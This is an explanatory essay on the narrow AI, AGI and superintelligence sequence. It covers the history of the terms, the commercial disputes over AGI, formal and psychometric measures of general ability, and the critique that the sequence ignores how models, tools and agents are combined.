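# Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as stages of progress, and the criticism that they measure only single models

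## Where the sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence came from

Writers on artificial intelligence often describe its progress as a sequence from narrow AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) give the standard definitions in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They define narrow AI as a system that performs a single function at human level or better but cannot adapt to new goals and contexts. An AGI can learn and do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. An ASI surpasses humans' cognitive abilities in virtually all domains and may set its own goals. They add that ASI could emerge if an AGI repeatedly improved itself.

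Critics object that this three-level sequence ranks a single system by how hard a problem it can solve (its cognitive depth) and leaves out how models, tools, memory and people are arranged and connected (system architecture). They think architecture may matter as much as depth.

The sequence fits current AI systems awkwardly. O'Neill and colleagues report that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow AI, alongside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, although it drafts contracts, translates and writes software.

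### One model, one agent, a team of agents

Suppose an employee pastes some sales figures into a chat window and asks for a draft report on the company's last quarter. A model (a single trained neural network) reads the text and writes the report in one pass. It cannot open the company's ledger, so it must leave a gap or guess if a figure is missing.

The same model can also run in a loop. It takes an action, such as opening a spreadsheet or running a calculation, sees the result and chooses the next action. A model used this way is called an agent. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, carries out the actions, keeps a file of notes between steps and stores standing instructions, such as how the company rounds its numbers. The neural network is the same as before, but the report is now based on the ledger.

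The company could go further and use a multi-agent system, in which several agents exchange messages while working on one task that an orchestrator divides among them. One agent collects the figures, another compares them with last year's, a third writes the draft, and a fourth checks every number in it against the ledger and sends back the errors. All of them may run on the same model. The finance director reads the result, changes a paragraph and signs it. A rating based only on the model would be the same for the chat window and the multi-agent system.

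The benefit of the software around a model varies by task and can shrink as models improve. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, described both effects in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that letting a model write notes to itself on a scratchpad had worked far better than he thought reasonable, whereas two years earlier people had expected models to need room for very long texts instead. But he also compared scaffolding to training wheels, and said that some of the written instructions OpenAI's staff had painstakingly built up during the year now made the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, perform worse.

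### How one threshold became three

Superintelligence, the last stage in the sequence, is the oldest of the three ideas. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. He described no intermediate stage, and he compared a single machine with an individual person.

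The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on how new technologies might upset the military balance. Mark Gubrud wrote it as a graduate student at the University of Maryland. He used the phrase for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need it. Such a system might run a factory or plan a battle, and it need not be conscious to meet his definition.

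Few people noticed, and the phrase was proposed again a few years later. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a title for a collection of essays on machines with broad abilities. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book under that name in 2007. The word "general" was a protest against the field's focus at the time, when most researchers were building programs that did one thing each. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, gives the examples of reading zip codes, detecting card fraud and filtering spam. She dates the term to the early 2000s, and the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, dates it to around 2007. Both are describing this revival and don't mention Gubrud.

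Pennachin and Goertzel's definition of AGI, which Toner quotes, describes a software program that solves varied problems in varied domains and controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries and dispositions. It requires autonomy but not human-level ability, so a fairly weak program could meet it and a brilliant one that waits for instructions would not. Later definitions mostly set the threshold at human level. Todd calls this a natural place to draw the line, but grants that breadth and capability are both continuous and that any cut-off is ultimately arbitrary.

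The philosopher David Chalmers used the levels as steps in an argument. In *The Singularity* (2010), he used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, and that if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after. He concluded that there will be AI++. Each premise holds only if no disaster or deliberate restraint gets in the way. The argument depends mostly on the two conditional premises, which rest on Good's idea that a machine that surpasses its designers can design its own successor. Without those premises, reaching one level gives no reason to expect the next.

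Tim Urban popularised the scheme in *The AI Revolution* (2015), a two-part essay on his blog Wait But Why. It presented narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence (ASI) as three levels that AI would reach in that order. His example of narrow AI was a program that can beat the world chess champion but do nothing else. He described AGI as a computer as smart as a human across the board, and ASI as anything from a computer slightly smarter than a human to one trillions of times smarter.

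These writers variously set out to make a forecast, warn about weapons, complain about research priorities, prove a philosophical claim and explain the subject to the public. The three-level sequence combines ideas from all of them. It also keeps the way most of them wrote, which was to describe a single machine, program or computer and measure it against a person, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of superintelligence allowed for a group.

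### The words in contracts, company names and announcements

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 gave AGI an economic meaning, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In July 2019 Microsoft invested in the company and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a term from research debates now had large financial consequences.

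The charter's definition was too loose for that purpose, and the two companies kept replacing it, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum returns due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence, which runs through 2032, non-exclusive and agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this wording that the AGI clause is no longer in force. Brockman supported that inference in September,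 when he told reporters that no contractual trigger depended on the term any longer and that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report that M.G. Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Meanwhile, the industry's vocabulary shifted from AGI to superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Meta gathered its AI groups into Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team later that year. By then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was calling AGI "not a super-useful term", as Fortune (2025) reported. In 2026 he called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He said people at OpenAI talked more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

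OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In the Stratechery interview before the release, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and guessed that most people would place the threshold somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one.

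Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra. He had already declared it twice before, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). On a podcast in March he had offered a test for AGI, the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post did not mention it. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that the achievement stays "a hypothetical" until someone builds such a business with an AI model, or an agent builds one alone.

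The AGI Society, which grew out of the research community around Goertzel, examined both statements a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and added that no generally accepted test exists. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The society noted that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny, and warned against crediting Astra with abilities that several systems had shown together. That is the right rule for a claim about one model, but someone who wanted to know what OpenAI could now do would count both models together.

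### Definitions that cannot all be right about the same system

A stated definition would have made the September claims easier to check, but it would not have ended the argument if Aguilera Briones (2026) is right in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The paper sorts well-known definitions of AGI into five families by what each counts as the achievement, and adds a sixth position that rejects any threshold. It then works out what each family implies about the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

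| Family | What counts as AGI | Verdict on the systems of 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Matching or beating humans on a set of cognitive tasks | Yes, for anyone who accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Economic | Doing most valuable work as well as people, and more cheaply (OpenAI's charter) | Open, without evidence that AI is replacing labour broadly |
| Graded levels | A high enough place on a grid of breadth and performance (Google DeepMind) | "Emerging" AGI, below the "competent" level |
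| Psychometric | Matching a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains | No: severe weakness in long-term memory, among other gaps |
| Skill acquisition | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently (François Chollet) | No: 24% for the best 2025 competition entry on puzzles that humans find easy |
| Rejection of a threshold | Nothing | No verdict |

Two people can therefore compare the same system with the well-educated adult and reach opposite conclusions, because one looks at a list of tasks on which the system beats the adult and the other looks at the adult's whole range of abilities, which the system doesn't match. Further tests of the system won't settle which comparison to use.

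Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the scoring criteria and did all the scoring alone, and concedes that nobody has yet checked whether other raters would agree. Some of the verdicts are also out of date. Astra has since come close to a perfect score, in one of two set-ups, on the successor to the puzzle test in the table. The main finding depends less on any single score. It holds as long as systems are far better at some things than at others, because such systems will meet some definitions and fail the rest. A system that outdid people at everything would meet all five families of definitions.

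In the study, Aguilera Briones describes the economic family as covering "a system, or collection of systems", and uses no such wording for the other four. This bears on the critics' complaint because, if the measure is the work done, a team of agents that produces a quarterly report can qualify as readily as a single model.

Toner reaches a similar diagnosis from the history of the word. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" because people use the term for several related ideas as if they were one. This did no harm when AGI was far off, since anyone who said "AGI" in 2005 clearly meant something much more capable and general than a spam filter. If progress had been smooth, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a doctoral graduate, systems might also have met all the definitions at about the same time. But progress was uneven, and the best systems now meet some definitions and not others. She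 writes that one speaker may mean OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third a conscious machine that works like a brain. In her view the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way earlier systems were not.

She wants people to name the event they care about: AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, or AI with moral status. She says "superintelligence" is just as vague, but superintelligence is still far enough off that the term can indicate a direction.

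Todd agrees that precise milestones are valuable but gives a reason for keeping a human-level line. He argues that AI below that line remains a tool that makes people more productive, while a system that can do almost everything a person can would be more like new workers, or even a new species. In his view, calling today's systems AGI therefore misleads people about how much change is still to come. Writing some months before Astra, he judged that AI had not met the leading definitions of AGI. He also responded to the claim that models were already intelligent enough and lacked only the right scaffolding. Some of the gaps looked to him like gaps in raw skill. Even if only scaffolding was missing, he argued, building it was part of the challenge, so AGI would not exist until someone had built it. On that view, AGI is a property of the finished system, including its harness, so the sequence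 does not rank models alone.

### Who gains from a loose threshold

A loose threshold for AGI lets speakers choose when to say it has arrived. Aguilera Briones points out that the same firm can present AGI as distant when it wants to limit regulation and as near when it wants capital. Huang sells the chips used to train Astra, and his post promised 400,000 more, as The Next Web reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Its contract with Microsoft had also changed. Under the October 2025 terms, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel and put Microsoft's rights in question. By September 2026 a declaration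 no longer had those consequences. The timing is suggestive but does not prove motive, and a speaker with an interest in a claim may still be right.

Sceptics can also exploit the loose definition of AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied to Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", which was true of the post. But Marcus had helped to draw up a ten-task test, and the research firm Forrester complains in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. One of them, according to Roytburg, is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do.

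OpenAI applied a much narrower threshold to Astra in the same week. Its safety policy sets a "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests when it judged that Astra could reach that level, and then limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Altman had said "I don't think it matters" when an interviewer asked him, shortly before Brockman's briefing, how significant a declaration of AGI would be.

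## The case for ranking AI by the general ability of one system

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold covers one danger. A regulator who knows that a model has reached it learns nothing about the model's skill in chemistry or contract law, and needs another test for each new concern. People who rank AI by general ability want a measurement that carries over from one kind of task to another, an idea they borrow from research on human intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen's view that intelligence is a general factor running through all types of performance. If he is right, testing many kinds of performance gives an estimate of that general factor.

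AI systems show a similar pattern. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that a variety of AI abilities correlate closely with the computing power used in training. If more computing power improves a model's reading, mathematics and programming together, then what the model can do seems to come mainly from its own ability, which the surrounding software helps it use. That software can give a model a calculator, but the model still has to choose the right calculation and notice an absurd answer. The same correlation would appear if a model had many separate abilities that each improved with more training, so it makes a general ability plausible but doesn't establish that one exists.

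Supporters of this approach judge a system by its results. The philosopher Ned Block objected to such tests in 1981 by imagining a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. John Searle argued that a system could give all the right answers without understanding any of them. Legg and Hutter reply that a machine which succeeds across a huge range of problems is powerful, whether it uses a clever algorithm or a table. They argue that a broad enough test will detect understanding if it improves performance, and they see no practical reason to care about understanding that makes no measurable difference.

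Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind took the same position in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. The first of their six principles for defining AGI is to focus on "capabilities, not processes". Scientists have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious, but they can check whether it did the task. A system's rank therefore doesn't depend on what is inside it, including whether it holds one model or several.

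### Legg and Hutter's score over all computable tasks

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and set out to express that definition as an equation. An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, including a person, a chess program or a model in a loop. An environment is whatever sends the information and hands out rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best policy is to guess one every time if the coins are fair, but it may be to guess none or two if they are heavily biased, and an intelligent player works this out from the tosses. Nobody has to explain the goal, because the player can learn it from the rewards. Almost any game,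 exam or puzzle can take the same form.

The score covers every environment that a computer program could generate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all carry equal weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already rely on it: the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight. The score of an agent π is then

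Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ, and V is the total reward that the agent can expect in each one, which never exceeds 1.

Suppose that only three tasks existed, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Task | Weight | System A | System B | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
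| **Score** | | **0.575** | **0.70** | **0.125** |

System A gets 0.45 from the first task and 0.125 from the second. System B gets 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05 from the three tasks. B improves most over A on the most complex task, but that gain of 0.4 adds less to its score than its gain of 0.3 on the 2-bit task. The specialist comes last even though it does the most complex task perfectly.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, low because it played superbly in one fairly complex environment but could do nothing in others. They place it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked so far, because that program would learn simple patterns in almost any environment. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player, while the computer would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

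Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment with an intricate structure would be very easy if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did. The weights depend on complexity because Legg and Hutter want their measure to favor agents that find the simplest account of their surroundings.

The scale runs from an agent that acts at random up to AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter, which considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to compute things that no computer can. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses this scale to place AGI and superintelligence on one continuum. Without calculating anyone's score, the report uses the formula to argue that "more intelligent" keeps a meaning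 far above human level, so writers can discuss the route from AGI to ASI without fixing the exact point at which either begins.

The formula is a definition rather than a test, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random, but the definition is still sound and the checks are still useful. A practical test of intelligence might generate environments at random, run the agent in each and weight the results. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building one from the definition "is not straightforward".

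A more awkward problem with using the score to locate AGI is that Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would fall on it, so it cannot mark the human level. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they thought a person might do no better than some learning algorithms in arbitrary computable worlds.

The weights are also open to dispute. Suppose a second reference computer needed 3 bits for the first toy task and only 1 bit for the third. System A would then score about 0.24, System B about 0.51 and the specialist 0.5, putting the specialist well ahead of A. The example exaggerates the effect because its tasks are only a few bits long. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple reference computers to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to remove the choice. *A Decision Theoretic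 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on how well an agent makes decisions across many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

Genewein and colleagues consider the complaint that "all computable tasks" is far too broad a set for comparisons with people. They suggest that one could limit the sum to tasks of current or future human interest, or give such tasks extra weight. That would make the score more relevant, but somebody would have to decide which tasks interest humans, the kind of decision Legg and Hutter designed the formula to avoid.

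### Google DeepMind's grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues measure AI against people rather than on a universal scale. Their grid has two dimensions: performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with humans, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The examples in the grid date from September 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
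|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
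| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this cell is ASI) |

Above the "emerging" level, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, so a system does not need a robot body to qualify.

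The three-level sequence has no good place for ChatGPT. On the grid, it is general but weak, while Siri is narrow but competent. The grid's levels also put several rival definitions of AGI in order. Morris and colleagues place the view that the language models of 2023 were already AGI at "emerging", Legg's own definition at "competent" and OpenAI's charter at "exceptional". People who had seemed to contradict each other about AGI may have been describing different levels.

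Two of the other principles keep the grid focused on ability rather than market events. A system qualifies if it could do the work, even if no one has deployed it, because laws, ethics and public opinion can delay deployment even when the system is capable. The tests should use tasks that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score automatically.

Autonomy has its own six-level scale, which runs from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as a fully autonomous agent. A consultant does substantial work when a person asks for it, while an expert leads the work and the person gives guidance. Morris and colleagues keep this scale separate from ability because the people who deploy a system choose how much freedom it gets, and they may sensibly use a very capable system only as a tool. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes high autonomy in its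 definition of AGI.

To count as competent AGI on DeepMind's scale, a system must reach the 50th percentile on *most* cognitive tasks, so it could still fail badly at a minority of them. There is no agreed list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues call their own placements approximate until a standard benchmark exists. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that DeepMind's scale treats generality as either narrow or general, when breadth comes in degrees. They propose five grades, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes both schemes. A system that learns to do many new tasks modestly well would move up Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale but may stay at the same level on DeepMind's.

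### A score based on human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The group of 33 includes the sceptic Gary Marcus, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in human intelligence testing. To make their definition measurable, they take their list of abilities from psychology's Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which researchers derived from a century of statistical work on which test results rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew's version lists sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and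 touch.

Each of their ten abilities is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Why the Congress of Vienna met | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Calculus and probability problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
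| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's grocery list | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

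Another version of the paper gives GPT-5 58%. Half of the shortfall comes from memory storage, speed and working memory, which ties with two other abilities for the third-largest gap. GPT-5 scored zero for storage, meaning it kept no lasting record of new experience. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year of October 2025. Companies have released several generations of models since then, so the table shows how the measure works but is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

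The measure's tests stop at what a well-educated adult can do, so GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. A system that could produce the recent Navier–Stokes proof, which Genewein and colleagues cite, would receive the same 10 points. The score can show how far a system is from AGI, but it cannot rank systems that have passed that level. DeepMind's grid has a similar limit because its top row includes every system better than the best human.

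Legg and Hutter had criticised this approach in 2007, when other researchers proposed human intelligence tests for machines. Such tests assume that whoever takes them can do more than answer test questions. This is true of people but may not be true of a computer, which could earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this by specifying kinds of tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and by advising examiners to reword questions in case a company has trained its model on similar ones. But people have to grade the answers by hand, and two graders may arrive at different totals.

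*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a stricter procedure. Examiners would keep the questions private, and an outside party would audit both the tests and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI systems under the same conditions, so that the human standard came from data. Much of this remains a plan, because good tests of attention, learning, social understanding and awareness of one's own thinking are still scarce.

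Their list also has ten entries, but unlike that of Hendrycks and colleagues, it has separate entries for attention, for planning and self-control, and for social cognition. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, so a faster chip could raise a model's general ability on their list without changing it on the other.

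### Uneven abilities and the single number

GPT-5's total of 57 combines full marks for mathematics with none for storing memories. Someone who did moderately well at everything could get the same total with very different abilities. Critics of the three-level sequence argue from this that a single rank hides what matters, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who designed the psychometric score, concede much of the point. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but they add the ten marks together, so a high mark in one area can make up for a zero in another. In their example, a system with no memory storage could score 90% and behave like someone with amnesia. They warn that tools can disguise such gaps, call the total a convenience that may mislead, and recommend publishing all ten marks beside it.

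*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) also gives each system a single score, but calculates it differently. It rates systems on ten features, including planning, memory, tool use and economic output, and combines the ratings with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them. This gives systems with uneven abilities a lower score than an ordinary average would. With two equally weighted abilities, a system rated 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, while a system rated 0.5 on both gets 0.5 either way. Chojecki also prefers to measure what a system achieves in open-ended work rather than how closely its abilities resemble a person's.

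*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies a family of averages to the ten psychometric abilities, varying an exponent that controls how heavily weak spots count, then summarises the results across the whole range. GPT-5 scores 57% with an exponent of 1, which is the plain average, and about 49% with an exponent of one half. At zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5 scores zero because it lacks memory storage. These measures address the complaint that strengths can hide weaknesses, but somebody must still decide how severe the penalty should be.

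Burnell and colleagues would replace the single number with the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms on each of their ten faculties. A system below the median on any of them would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample across the board, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in it. Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions from a 99th-percentile result.

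AI systems can sometimes be ranked even when each is scored on several abilities. In the psychometric table, GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks higher under any weights that give some credit to the areas where it improved. This is the strongest argument for ranking by general ability, and it applies to many comparisons between one generation of models and the next. It does not apply to a comparison between GPT-5 and a person, who would score higher on memory and might score lower on mathematics. The three-level sequence depends on that comparison with human ability, and its result changes with the weights.

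Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems have uneven abilities, but keep their definition of AGI as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already exceed people in many respects, they expect the first system that meets the definition to be superhuman at many tasks. On this account, AGI still marks a real threshold, so long as a system's weakest important abilities determine when the system crosses it.

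### Why "twice as capable" has no fixed meaning

GPT-5's score of 57% is slightly more than double GPT-4's 27%, but that does not make GPT-5 twice as capable, because the ratio depends on which abilities are counted and how they are weighted. If we leave out vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing, and rescale the other eight abilities to 100, the scores become 59% and 34%, and the ratio drops from 2.1 to 1.7. A point for reading equals a point for reaction speed only because Hendrycks and colleagues decided that it should, and they say that other weights would be reasonable.

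DeepMind's levels don't measure ability in equal steps either. One step runs from the 50th percentile to the 90th and another from the 99th to beyond every human, and nobody can say which is the larger gain in ability. Statistical methods can combine many tests into one index, as the research group Epoch AI does, but the distances between models on that index depend on the curve statisticians choose to relate ability to test results.

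The evaluation organisation METR reports AI progress in minutes, a unit everyone understands. It times skilled people on software tasks and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It estimated 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Minutes have a true zero and equal steps, so they measure task length accurately, but how ability relates to task length is unknown. If ability rose in proportion to minutes, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have exceeded all the earlier progress in AI.

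How far one system outscores another on Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of reference computer, although the measure seems better suited to such comparisons because twice the score means twice the weighted reward. In the toy case, System B beats System A by 22% with the first set of weights and by 116% with the second. Converting between measures is no easier because, as Aguilera Briones argues, the rival definitions measure different quantities.

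The defenders' best reply is that they need to know which systems are more capable, but seldom by how much. Genewein and colleagues require only that superintelligence lie far above AGI on the continuum, and they use the Legg and Hutter score to explain what "above" means, without taking numerical values from it. Percentiles are also useful even if the steps between them are unequal. An employer who learns that a system outperforms 90% of skilled translators can act on that without knowing how much better the 90th percentile is than the 80th. The human standard can change as better tools make people more capable, so Genewein and colleagues tie AGI to the median individual of today.

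A ranking can show that GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4, but not by how much, or whether progress is speeding up. Critics of the three-level sequence face the same limit when they suggest that architecture may matter as much as depth, because that claim compares the sizes of two gains, which no general scale can measure. Researchers can give the same tasks to a better model and to a better arrangement of the old one and compare the success rates, but the result applies only to the tasks they chose.

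## The case that ability comes from how models are combined

Critics' basic point is that the three-level sequence treats cognitive depth and system architecture as one variable. They can make this point without a common unit of ability. A company can change the depth or the architecture without changing the other. It can put a better model behind the same chat window, or keep the old model and give it the ledger, a calculator and a second agent that checks its sums.

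Suppose that the quarterly report from the earlier example includes one hard accounting problem, such as how to value a half-finished contract.

| | Alone in a chat window | In a well-organised team with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Guesses the missing figures and gets the contract wrong | Takes every figure from the ledger but still gets the contract wrong |
| Strong model | Values the contract correctly if someone pastes in the details, but has no source for the missing figures | Gets both right |

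The table adds depth from top to bottom and architecture from left to right. An evaluator who tests the bare model will give both columns the same rank. One who tests the finished product will rank the right column higher, but that rank won't show whether the company bought a better model or organised the old one better. O'Neill and colleagues define each of the three levels by what "a system" can do, which allows either kind of test. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a critique of the idea of AGI, traces the problem to AI researchers' habit of treating intelligence as something that first appears in an isolated unit and linking the units together only later.

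Few people would deny that depth and architecture are separate variables. The critics also suggest that architecture may matter as much as depth, and to support this they have to compare the top right cell with the bottom left. In the example, the systems in these two cells succeed and fail on opposite tasks.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) grades current models and older programs such as Soar, which researchers built from explicit parts meant to reproduce the workings of a mind, by how many of five components each has. Every current system in the comparison lacks two of them, motivation and an organised structure of knowledge, but a Soar agent still cannot do what a leading model does. The paper concludes that a system's capability no longer tracks how complete its architecture is. Architecture here means the parts inside one agent, not a team of agents. The result partly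 supports the critics because it confirms that capability and architectural completeness can vary separately, but depth mattered far more in this case.

### Many bounded services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives an early and detailed version of the criticism. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He expects superintelligent ability to come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task for a person or another program, rather than from one agent that can do everything. His standard example is a translation service, which might draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology but would still only turn one text into another.

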